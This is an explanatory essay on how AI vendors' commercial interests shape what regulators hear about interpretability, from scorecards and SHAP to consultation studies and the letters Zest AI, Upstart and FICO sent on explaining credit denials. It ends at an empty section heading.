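# How vendors' commercial interests shape what regulators are told about AI interpretability

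## What is AI interpretability, and why do regulators ask its sellers about it?

AI interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Many policy texts call this "explainability". Some writers distinguish the two terms but disagree on how. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "interpretability" for a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the reasons behind an output, and they note that the US standards agency NIST roughly reverses these meanings.

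The idea is popular with governments. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites a 2019 survey that found transparency or explainability in 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents. Officials who write such demands into rules need to know what is technically possible, and they often learn it from vendors, meaning firms that earn money from a model, explanation tool, audit or safety product that the rule would affect. A vendor's commercial interest is a reason to check its technical claims, though it does not make them false. Checking them first requires some understanding of what they mean.

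### One loan, two models

When a homeowner applies for a line of credit secured on the house, the lender wants to know how likely she is to fall behind on payments. For a public competition, the credit-scoring company FICO released real, anonymised data on about 10,000 such applications. Each record included 23 facts from the applicant's credit file and whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

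An inherently interpretable model is one that its makers build simply enough, or under enough constraints, that its own structure shows how inputs produce outputs. One competition entry, which *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) sets out in full, works like a scorecard. Its builders sorted the 23 facts into ten groups, one of them for the length of the credit history. They cut each fact into ranges and gave each range a number of points. The points in a group yield a probability of default for that group alone, and the ten probabilities then combine:

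risk = σ(b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀)

Here each p is a group's probability, each w is a weight learned from the data, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The builders also constrained the direction of effects, so that a better outside credit rating can never raise the predicted risk. Because this is the whole calculation, a loan officer can trace a refusal back to the group that contributed most, then to the fact within that group that mattered most. Anyone can see how the model works, but its quality has to be judged separately.

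Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a large neural network that uses the same 23 facts. Thousands of parameters interact, so nobody can follow a refusal by reading them. The lender can still get a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. One popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

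Suppose the network gives a typical applicant a 20% risk of default. Heavy debt alone would raise that to 30%, a short credit history alone to 26%, and the two together to 44%. The rule divides the 24-point increase by adding the facts in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Debt adds 10 points if it goes in first and 18 if it goes in second, so it gets 14. Credit history gets the other 10, so the scores add up to exactly 24. But if an applicant with both problems was told that debt added 14 points and paid it off, her risk would drop by 18. This is because the two facts together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the rule splits that extra between them.

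### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation can never match the model perfectly. If it did, a lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for one in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

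Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may get the reasons wrong. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can approximate COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it. If Rudin is right, ProPublica mistook a plausible explanation for a faithful one, even though it had no rival software to sell.

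But her impossibility argument applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual explanation claims much less. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again with the higher figure, and the statement may be exactly true. But it leaves out other changes that would have worked just as well.

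The applicant can check very little from outside. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes credit-score notices that list a consumer's use of less than 30% of her available credit as a strength and her having fewer than five open accounts as a risk. Both remarks may be faithful to the hidden formula, but she can't tell whether they are, or whether she should open another account.

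Researchers disagree about how much of this trouble a lender needs to take on. Rudin holds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs. The competition team's paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), makes the same general point about data like FICO's. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more willing to accept that better performance can mean less explainability. If complex models do perform better, a ban on black boxes could cost lenders a great deal of money.

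### When the model is a chatbot

Suppose the lender goes further and has a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, read the whole application and write a recommendation. There is then no short list of inputs to divide the points among. A loan officer can ask the model for its reasons and get a fluent answer, but nothing guarantees that the answer describes how the model produced the recommendation.

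Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the internal computations of a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Another approach starts with a human concept and looks for the parts that track it. In the loan case, a researcher might look for the parts of the model that respond to a recent job loss, alter them, and see whether the recommendation changes. The computations researchers find can be strange. They found that one small network did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a tool from the mathematics of waves, instead of the simpler arithmetic a person would use.

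The field aims to do much more than SHAP, since success would let people predict how a model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that it still had "considerable distance to cover" towards most of its goals. Sharkey's co-authors included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build large models, and of Goodfire, an interpretability company. A regulator would struggle to assemble an expert panel on the subject without people from such companies.

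### Who gains from which rule

Rudin has proposed banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Vendors of black-box models could lose sales under such a rule.

Sellers of complex models would lose most from a rule requiring interpretable models, and would do far better under one that accepts post-hoc explanations. COMPAS, for example, takes in more than 130 factors, and customers pay for a licence. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules, using age, sex and past offences, matches its accuracy on data from one Florida county, and it is hard to charge for three rules. By her reading of its documentation, COMPAS would itself be interpretable if its owner published it, so secrecy, more than complexity, keeps outsiders from understanding it.

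The same ban would bring customers to companies that sell interpretable models. The credit bureau Equifax has a proprietary explainable lending technology. FICO also deliberately constrains its models. In AI Loves Data's *Solving Explainable AI Challenges For The FICO Score*, an employee called the score "probably the most scrutinized model in the world" and said that everything in it had to stay explainable. Rudin also suggests paying the makers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. That would end the makers' licence income, so a firm that supports the ban would have a financial reason to oppose this part of her plan.

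A company that sells explanation tools depends on complex models staying legal and on someone demanding explanations of them. US law already requires lenders to give reasons when they deny credit. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, that duty may steer lenders towards simpler models while also creating a market for tools designed to satisfy it. Rudin's proposed ban would shrink the market for explanation tools, and so would dropping the duty to explain, though sellers of complex models might welcome the second change.

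AI assurance means paid testing, auditing, certification or monitoring of AI systems. Firms that sell it gain from almost any rule that requires an outside check. Rudin's rule would benefit them because somebody would have to certify that no equally accurate simple model exists. There are serious arguments for private oversight. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed a market of private regulators because public rule-making moves more slowly than AI and governments have little money to catch up. Clark was then working at OpenAI, one of the firms such regulators would oversee.

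Frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, have less to fear from Rudin's wording, since nobody has an interpretable model that matches a leading chatbot. They would have more to fear from a rule against releasing any model that its maker cannot explain. A developer or its investors can oppose such a rule by claiming either that the science is too young to write into law or that the problem is already solved. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the second claim in 2023, when it told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box issue. A developer with a large interpretability team might even welcome a requirement that smaller rivals could not meet.

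So the industry has no single view to give regulators. Buyers and sellers also have different interests. A bank that licenses a model has to validate it, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the provider may refuse to explain how it works. They also cite a UK survey in which half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

### How firms reach regulators

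An agency that has not yet settled on a policy can issue a request for information, an open call for facts and views. Once it has a draft, it consults formally. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that a US agency generally publishes the proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Outside the United States, comments are usually called consultation responses. Parliamentary committees gather written evidence and question witnesses, usually in public. Firms also publish reports called white papers on their own initiative, and can later cite them in their comments.

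The public may see little of the lobbying that takes place in private meetings, calls and emails. Standards committees attract even less attention. Engineers from firms with a stake in the outcome sit on them and help draft technical definitions, which a law may later adopt by reference.

### Dependence and capture

The seller has the model, the data and the people who built it. A regulator usually has to ask for the model and data, and compete on salary for the people. In the United States, the risk of a legal challenge gives agencies another reason to consult industry. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains that an agency wants its rule to survive in court, and that the firms most likely to sue also know the technical weak points. Even officials who distrust these firms therefore involve them early. One official at the Environmental Protection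 Agency told an interviewer that rules written without industry's help would be ridiculous "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

Wagner and two colleagues counted the contacts that the agency logged before it proposed rules on toxic air pollutants. They found an average of 153 contacts per rule with industry, 9 with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. The study was preliminary and concerned air pollution rules, so its figures do not carry over to AI, but AI vendors plausibly have the same incentive to contact regulators.

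Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Heavy contact between an industry and its regulator is not enough to show capture, and neither is a rule that benefits the industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test. Whoever alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively to bring it about.

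In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) thinks that large technology firms are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and he counts this as a reason to leave AI mostly to general law. Carpenter and Moss had already criticized earlier writers for similar reasoning. They argue that regulatory capture comes in degrees, and that a rule weakened by industry may still serve the public better than no rule. Their approach is more useful for interpretability, where one group of vendors may win a bad rule at the expense of another and the damage has to be judged case by case.

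Information capture, a concept Wagner introduced, means gaining influence over a regulator by controlling the volume, complexity or supply of technical information. It requires no bad intent. Her main concern was volume. US agencies must consider everything that participants send, participants do none of the work of reading it, and the threat of litigation rewards those who put every technical objection on the record. Groups with little money fall behind and then drop out, which leaves the agency facing one well-informed side. Honest staff can see this happening and be unable to stop it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the same episode would count as capture only if somebody had intended it.

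With AI, what vendors withhold may matter more than how much they send. A regulator cannot test an explanation's fidelity without access to the model, and a vendor can refuse that access in a two-page letter. Tran and colleagues found that, in US public comments on AI, businesses did not send more technical information than other commenters, which gives little support to the idea that comments alone produce information capture. Their method could not detect what firms told officials before a proposal appeared, the stage at which Wagner found public interest groups almost entirely absent.

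## Who answers government consultations on AI, and what evidence do they bring?

The White House received 10,068 comments when it asked the public in 2025 what its AI Action Plan should contain. IFP, a US think tank, used AI to sort the comments and reported that about 93% came from individuals (*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?*, 2025). Nearly all the individuals wrote about copyright, and over 90% of their comments were very short and proposed nothing substantive. IFP picked out 721 comments from organisations as the most likely to contain real policy ideas.

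Other consultations drew a different mix. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, asked for views on AI devices that change after approval. *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework* (Smith, Abhari and colleagues, 2020) counted 125 comments after removing duplicates and spam, 64 of them from companies, industry associations and people working in industry. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses to a European Commission consultation, about 40% of them from businesses and their associations. In Australia, firms sent 24% of responses and individuals 36%, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025). That paper compares three countries and attributes the differences to local concerns about AI and to how each government publicised and designed its consultation.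 The draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew over 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society.

Industry respondents do not outnumber everyone else in every AI consultation. Headcount is a poor measure of dominance anyway, because agencies do not add up votes, and a count treats an illustrator's one-paragraph comment the same as a chipmaker's long technical submission. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) describe US commenting as long dominated by well-resourced participants with specialist knowledge. They add that language models might help other citizens write better comments, or might help those same participants even more.

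### Ties that nobody declared

A professor who comments on a consultation may be paid by a device maker. Smith and colleagues tried to find out how often commenters in the FDA consultation had ties to industry. They counted every industry commenter as tied, along with every association that had both industry and other members. For academics, they searched company websites and the disclosures in each person's two most recent papers. For health professionals and members of the public, they also searched a federal database of industry payments. They counted a comment signed by several people as tied if at least one of them had a tie.

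By this method, 79 of the 125 comments (63%) came from parties with financial ties to industry. The researchers could confirm that the commenter had no ties for only 10 comments (8%), and could not tell either way for the other 36. No commenter from outside industry disclosed a tie.

Most of the 63% consists of the 64 comments that came openly from industry. Another five came from mixed associations, whose membership makes the tie clear. For the other ten, a reader would have had to search for the tie. Ten is a minimum, since some of the 36 unsettled comments may also have ties. But neither the FDA's advice to commenters nor the government's comment website mentioned declaring interests, so silence is weak evidence of concealment. Smith and colleagues want the FDA to start asking commenters to declare their interests.

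The researchers also defined a tie broadly, so a doctor who had taken a fee from a drug company with no AI products could count as tied. They did not record whether tied commenters wanted looser rules, partly because it was unclear whether the framework itself favoured industry. They measured how common ties were, and their data cannot show whether the ties affected what anyone wrote.

### Research is rare, and industry often paid for it

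Smith and colleagues found that 108 of the 125 FDA comments (86%) cited no scientific literature, even counting preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Five comments cited a systematic review or a meta-analysis, which pool earlier research on a question. No comment described a search for evidence that a reader could repeat.

Commenters with ties were no less likely to cite science than those without. Thirteen of the 79 with ties did, compared with one of the ten without. If one more person in the smaller group had cited a paper, the order would have reversed, so the comparison is weak. Still, it doesn't support the assumption that disinterested commenters bring better evidence.

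Research on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, gives some idea of where cited evidence comes from. Medicare invites public comments before deciding whether to cover a medical device nationally. For *Funding of evidence included within public comments*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2024) read all 681 comments on four such decisions, which concerned artificial hearts, two kinds of heart valve procedure and the removal of blood clots from the lungs. Medicare's administrators tell the public that comments citing published clinical evidence are the most helpful, but 60% of the comments cited none, and another 16% mentioned evidence that the researchers could not trace.

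The remaining 159 comments led to 198 different articles. Of these, 170 included a statement about funding or authors' interests. For 96 of the 170 (56%), a manufacturer that stood to gain from coverage had funded the study or paid at least one author.

Of the 159 comments that cited research, individual physicians wrote 93 and makers of the devices under review wrote only six. These totals don't show which commenters cited which articles, but a physician with no financial ties can easily cite research that a manufacturer funded. An official who checked only the physician's finances would miss that funding.

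None of this makes the research wrong, and there is often little else to cite, since industry pays for almost all studies of devices before approval. But Lu and colleagues point to evidence that industry-funded studies reach favourable conclusions more often. The four decisions they examined did not concern AI, but claims about proprietary AI models seem likely to depend on industry-funded research in the same way, because outsiders often cannot get access to study the models.

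### Businesses cite less than universities and civil society

Tran and colleagues counted evidence on a much larger scale. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files that US agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical copies from mass campaigns and files whose text they could not extract. This left 2,664 comments, apparently from only 26 of the dockets, judging by the output of one of their statistical models. They then used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against about a hundred comments they had labelled by hand.

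Long comments cite more sources than short ones, so the researchers estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in comments of the same length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table shows the other groups' rates as multiples of the business rate.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
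| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1† | 3.3 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2† |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8† |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

† The difference from the business rate may be due to chance.

Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that includes news articles, company blogs and technical reports. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited law at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with a firm sending an informal comment and its association making legal arguments to the agency.

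The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do it more, because an earlier study had found this in food companies' submissions to health consultations. Self-citation was common across groups, and 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis did it at least once. But 38 organisations produced 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

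When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 49% when civil society organisations cited theirs and 39% when universities did. A regulator who follows one of these business citations to a preprint finds a firm's account of its own work, which no journal or conference had accepted when the firm cited it. But the 64% comes from only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as something to study further. Preprints are also common in AI, making up 42% of all the research citations, and no type of commenter used them reliably more than another.

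In their discussion, Tran and colleagues write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but this does not fit the paper's figures. About 40% of the research papers that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. Universities also have funding and reputations to protect, so their self-citations need checking too.

### Does this rule out information capture?

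AI firms cite fewer sources in their comments than most other groups do. Tran and colleagues therefore doubt that comments alone produce information capture, since firms trying to overwhelm agencies with technical material would probably cite more. This evidence does not cover private lobbying, which other researchers have explored through interviews.

The inference counts against a crude version of the theory, in which firms overwhelm officials with academic papers. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's worry about total volume, because comparing comments of equal length removes most of the effect of volume. Tran and colleagues estimate that a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, which matches the gap between universities and businesses at equal length. So a business that writes ten pages where a university writes five would be expected to cite about as many sources,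 while giving officials twice as much to read.

Businesses may well write more. In the FDA consultation, the median comment from a party with ties was four pages long, compared with two and a half for the ten without ties. Businesses were also the largest group in Tran and colleagues' sample, with 709 of the 2,664 comments, not counting those from the trade associations that represent them.

The researchers also left out every attachment after the first, because the others were mostly duplicates or supporting material such as research papers. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so this may not matter much. But *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes earlier research in which organised interests sent massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits, and extra attachments would be a natural place for such material.

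The bigger problem is that a comment can be full of technical information and cite nothing. A vendor can describe its own test results, or assert that no method can explain its model. Neither would add to Tran and colleagues' count, yet an official without access to the model may be unable to answer either one. The researchers suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or their own authority. If businesses do this, they could cite very little and still control the supply of information.

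Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations, which cite the most sources, as "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen a decision-maker's options. They base this on the variety of sources these organisations cite. But they did not examine what commenters used each citation for, and a campaign group can cite varied sources that all support its own position.

### What businesses ask for

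The European Commission's 2020 consultation, held a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, shows more directly what commenters wanted. Its questionnaire used a scale from 1 to 5. Tallberg and colleagues started with 1,216 responses and excluded those from unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, which left 505.

Businesses were less worried about AI than anyone else, with an average level of concern of 3.92, compared with 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They also attached less importance to mandatory requirements, averaging 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs. But 4.18 is still high on a five-point scale, so these businesses were asking for lighter regulation rather than none. Technology companies may have been less worried than other businesses, though they wanted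 rules that were about as strict.

The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. One would expect this if commercial interest shapes the answers, but it would also fit another explanation Tallberg and colleagues give, that NGOs and unions in those countries have seen more of AI's harms.

One of the six questions about concerns was about AI taking actions that nobody can explain. Tallberg and colleagues combined the six answers into one score, but they found much the same pattern when they tested each question separately, so businesses were probably less worried about unexplainable AI as well. It is harder to tell whether businesses opposed a duty to explain, because none of the six requirements in the analysis was about explanations. They covered training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human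 oversight and liability.

Some respondents raised explainability in their written answers. One trade union body wanted the law to require that machine learning software be explainable if it makes decisions about people, especially workers, or forms part of a safety-critical system. Software that did not meet this requirement would be illegal. The Commission could learn from this answer what the union body wanted, but it would need technical evidence to find out whether any useful software could meet the requirement. It would need the same kind of evidence to check a vendor's claim that none could.

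### Do comments change anything?

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the topics in comments on the AI Action Plan with those in the finished plan. Individuals wrote about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mostly matched the private sector's concerns, such as security and development, and gave less room to those of individuals.

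A match like this does not show that the comments had any effect. The administration had announced its goal of American dominance in AI before it asked for comments, and many companies shared that goal. *AI in every home*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, compares the plan with 755 comments from organisations. It finds that the plan took up popular requests for energy infrastructure and AI education, but not the frequent requests for a national privacy law, guidance on copyright and firm limits on high-risk uses. The plan also gave high priority to a campaign against "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned.

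Political scientists have studied ordinary US rule-making for longer, and Tran and colleagues summarise their work. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, who had more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, above all businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which most AI vendors are well placed to supply.

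A newer study, *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love 2026), points the other way. It examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Tran and colleagues report its finding that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. The law encourages this. Levin (2025) explains that courts have expected agencies to respond to comments for decades, and that about ten years ago the Supreme Court described responding as a procedural duty.

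*When Will They Listen?* reports similar results for US rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the substance did so much less often. Agencies replied in most detail to objections to a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response.

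Love's finding is compatible with Yackee's, because agencies can turn down most requests and still favour businesses in the minority they accept. An unchanged rule can also be what commenters wanted, if they liked the proposal. If a vendor convinces officials early on that a model cannot be explained, the draft may never include a duty to explain it, and comparing the draft with the final rule would not reveal the vendor's influence. For AI, that comparison is often impossible because there is no final rule. Many of the dockets that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to a regulation, so the researchers could not test whether comments influenced the outcome.

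### Nobody has counted claims about interpretability

None of these researchers separated claims about interpretability from the rest of what commenters wrote. The FDA framework was about updates to devices. Tran and colleagues recorded which sources people cited, but not the arguments those sources supported. IFP found proposals to fund interpretability and explainability research among the comments on the AI Action Plan, but a commenter can ask for research money without claiming anything about how well current methods work.

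Suppose a credit-scoring company told an agency that its explanations always gave the true reasons for refusing credit. Tran and colleagues' method would count this as one business comment and record its number of citations, whether or not the claim was true. Someone would have to read the comment and test the claim to find out.

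## What did sellers of credit models tell US regulators about explaining a denial?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, requires US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Within 30 days of receiving a completed application, the lender must send a notice that either states the principal reasons for the refusal or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. These adverse action reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but they need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

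Regulation B lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons for a denial. Its official commentary gives two example methods for lenders that use scoring systems. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants, and then report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

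Even with a simple scorecard, the principal reason for a denial can depend on which of two approved comparisons the lender picks. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for the length of her credit history and 20 for her level of debt. People who only just passed averaged 25 and 30, so she is 15 points below them on history and 10 below on debt, which makes her short history the principal reason. Applicants overall averaged 22 and 38, so she is 12 points below that average on history and 18 below on debt, which makes her debt the principal reason.

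Machine learning made it harder for lenders to choose which reasons to give for a denial, and regulators asked for advice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2020) invited comments on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, partly to "address potential regulatory uncertainty". In March 2021 the bureau and four banking regulators put 17 questions to the public in the Federal Register's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The questions covered the limits of post-hoc methods, how a lender that uses AI can identify its reasons for a denial, and whether Regulation B was clear enough about this.

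### Asking for a method by name

Zest AI sells software that lenders use to build and run machine learning credit models and to generate the reasons for a denial. Its paper *Why the CFPB should encourage the use of AI in underwriting* (2020) is a lightly edited copy of its letter to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Zest warned against two common ways of finding denial reasons. With "drop one", a lender removes each fact from the model in turn and sees how far the score moves. With "impute median", the lender replaces each fact with the median value instead. Zest told the bureau that both methods pick the wrong reasons almost every time on machine learning models, while methods built on the Shapley value "accurately identify principal denial reasons every time".

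Zest was addressing a real problem, since drop one can understate the effect of factors that overlap. Suppose missed payments alone would add 20 percentage points to an applicant's risk, and so would a debt in collection, but the two together add only 22 because they largely duplicate each other. A newly opened account adds 10 more whatever else is on file. For an applicant with all three, removing either the missed payments or the collection debt lowers the risk by only 2 points, because the other remains. Removing the new account lowers it by 10, so the new account ranks as the main reason under drop one. The Shapley rule assigns 11 points each to the missed payments and the collection debt, and 10 to the new account.

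Most people would probably say that the Shapley answer better describes why the applicant was turned down, but the drop-one answer is correct if she wants to know which single change would lower her risk most. A claim to give the correct reason "every time" means little until someone has defined a correct reason, and Regulation B does not define one closely enough to settle a case like this.

Zest wrote that Lloyd Shapley proved his method is "the only reasonable way of assigning credit" in such games. Shapley proved something narrower, that only one rule satisfies a short list of mathematical conditions. Whether those conditions capture what a refused borrower should be told is a legal question. Zest also objected that the drop-one method relies on predictions for applicants who could not exist, such as one with no recorded income who still has a debt-to-income ratio. Shapley methods have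 a similar problem, because they also require estimating what the model would predict if some facts were missing.

The letter's main evidence was an experiment Zest AI ran during an event the bureau held in October 2020. Using a car-loan model and data from one Florida lender, Zest found that drop one identified the correct principal reason only 11% of the time and that impute median was almost always wrong. Zest did not explain in the letter how it determined the correct reason. If it used its own Shapley results as the standard for correctness, then the 11% only measures how often drop one agreed with the Shapley method, which would automatically have scored 100%.

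On this basis Zest asked the bureau for formal guidance "requiring the use of rigorous game-theoretic mathematical methods". The requirement would have covered logistic regression, a traditional statistical technique for credit scoring, as well as machine learning. Zest's case was weakest for traditional models, because it acknowledged that the drop one and impute median methods had been more accurate than game-theoretic ones on logistic regression in its own experiments.

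Zest was open about part of its interest, telling the bureau that lenders could already get these methods, "and not just from our company". The rule would have made a feature of Zest's product a legal requirement and created customers for everyone selling something similar. It would not have given Zest a monopoly, because the underlying mathematics is public.

Seven months later, Zest made a milder request. *Five simple policy changes that will unlock credit for millions of Americans* (Flo, 2021), written by Zest's chief legal officer, summarised what the company had told the five agencies. Zest now wanted them to clarify that Regulation B *allows* advanced explanation methods. It also wanted every lender and score provider to be required to document its credit models, a duty that then applied only to supervised institutions. Flo mentioned that Zest's clients can produce a nine-chapter compliance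 report by pressing the print button. He was also willing to give away Zest's tool for estimating applicants' race in discrimination tests, so not all of the proposals would have brought in money directly.

Upstart (2021) took nearly the opposite view of the law. Upstart supplies banks and credit unions with an AI model for approving and pricing loans. Like Zest, it uses SHAP, but it told the agencies that the existing rules were flexible enough, noting that they mandate neither a list of reasons nor a method for choosing among them. It asked for guiding principles and for new sample notices to replace forms written around traditional lending criteria. The firms' products may explain the difference. Zest sells explanation as part of its software and could gain from a strict standard that its method meets, while Upstart mainly needs banks and their examiners to accept a model it has already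 built.

The bureau's staff had written in a July 2020 blog post, a year before Upstart's letter, that Regulation B had enough built-in flexibility to accommodate AI, so the bureau may not have needed persuading.

Upstart also suggested that when several reasons for a denial were equally important, the lender could give priority to those the applicant can change. That would help someone who plans to reapply. But the notice could then omit a reason she cannot change, which may be the one that would make her suspect discrimination.

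### Opacity as a misunderstanding

Upstart said banks might be slow to adopt AI partly because of "misplaced perceptions" that the tools for explaining it were weak. As an example, it cited a 2017 report in which the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, named lack of interpretability as a key risk. In response, Upstart listed six techniques that it said could help people interpret complex models, including SHAP, permuted feature importance and LIME, which explains a complex model by fitting simple ones to small regions of it.

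Zest has since rejected two of the six techniques. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper for lenders, treats permuted feature importance as another name for drop one and states that there is no support for using it on machine learning models. It also calls LIME inaccurate for credit decisions. Upstart had said that a growing body of tools had largely dealt with the problem, while Zest says that some of those tools give consumers false reasons. The conflict shows that doubts about the tools were more than a misperception, since a competitor with a commercial interest in promoting AI lending shared some of them. It does not show that Upstart's own notices were wrong, because SHAP was the only technique Upstart said it used itself.

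The agencies had asked whether post-hoc methods have limits in explaining either a whole model or a single prediction. Upstart replied as if "post-hoc" meant monitoring a model after launch. It described comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, and the limitation it gave was that a lender may struggle at first to find out why a model is underperforming. This is useful information about accuracy, but it leaves out the possibility that SHAP could give an applicant the wrong reasons even when the model predicts defaults well.

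Upstart also wanted US bank regulators to revise for AI their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. It said examiners should expect validation "at the model level, not at the variable level", and a bank should not have to understand a vendor's model down to its code. Upstart noted that banks don't have to understand the credit scores they buy at that depth either, which is a fair point about equal treatment. But a denial notice is made of statements about individual variables or groups of them, and a bank could confirm that the whole model predicts well without knowing whether those statements are true.

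Upstart wrote that models used in lending decisions should be explainable to applicants, lenders and regulators, and it supported independent validation by third parties.

FICO has argued the opposite, that the opacity is real and its competitors take it too lightly. The company uses machine learning to explore data but says it relies on traditional scorecard technology to set the final weights. In a post about its research, FICO concluded that releasing pure machine learning models into the wider lending market would probably bring "systemic risk, market confusion, and lack of transparency for consumers". It recommended combining machine learning with human expertise, using an approach FICO had developed. FICO presented this work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, so the argument reached a regulator outside a consultation.

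FICO has a large stake in which scores the government accepts. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, must approve any credit score model they use, and FICO (2019) commented on a proposed rule for that process. In his 2021 list, Flo complained that the same process required an applicant to pay $400,000 in fees upfront and that few firms beyond the giant incumbents could afford to compete with the leading score.

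Zest has also responded to the charge of opacity by accusing FICO of it. Flo said in American Banker's *Fintechs slam the FICO score. The company's CEO says it's evolving* that "the biggest black box out there is FICO" and that FICO would not disclose the features in its model. FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, replied that the score was "100% explained" and that the company gives a complete set of variables and their weights. The article lists only five broad categories, such as payment history and outstanding debt, with a percentage for each.

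The two men were partly talking about different things. Secrecy can keep outsiders from understanding a model that its maker understands well, as Rudin argued of COMPAS. A regulator that wants to know whether a model is a black box therefore has to ask whether its maker understands it and, separately, whether outsiders can.

### Zest's case against interpretable models

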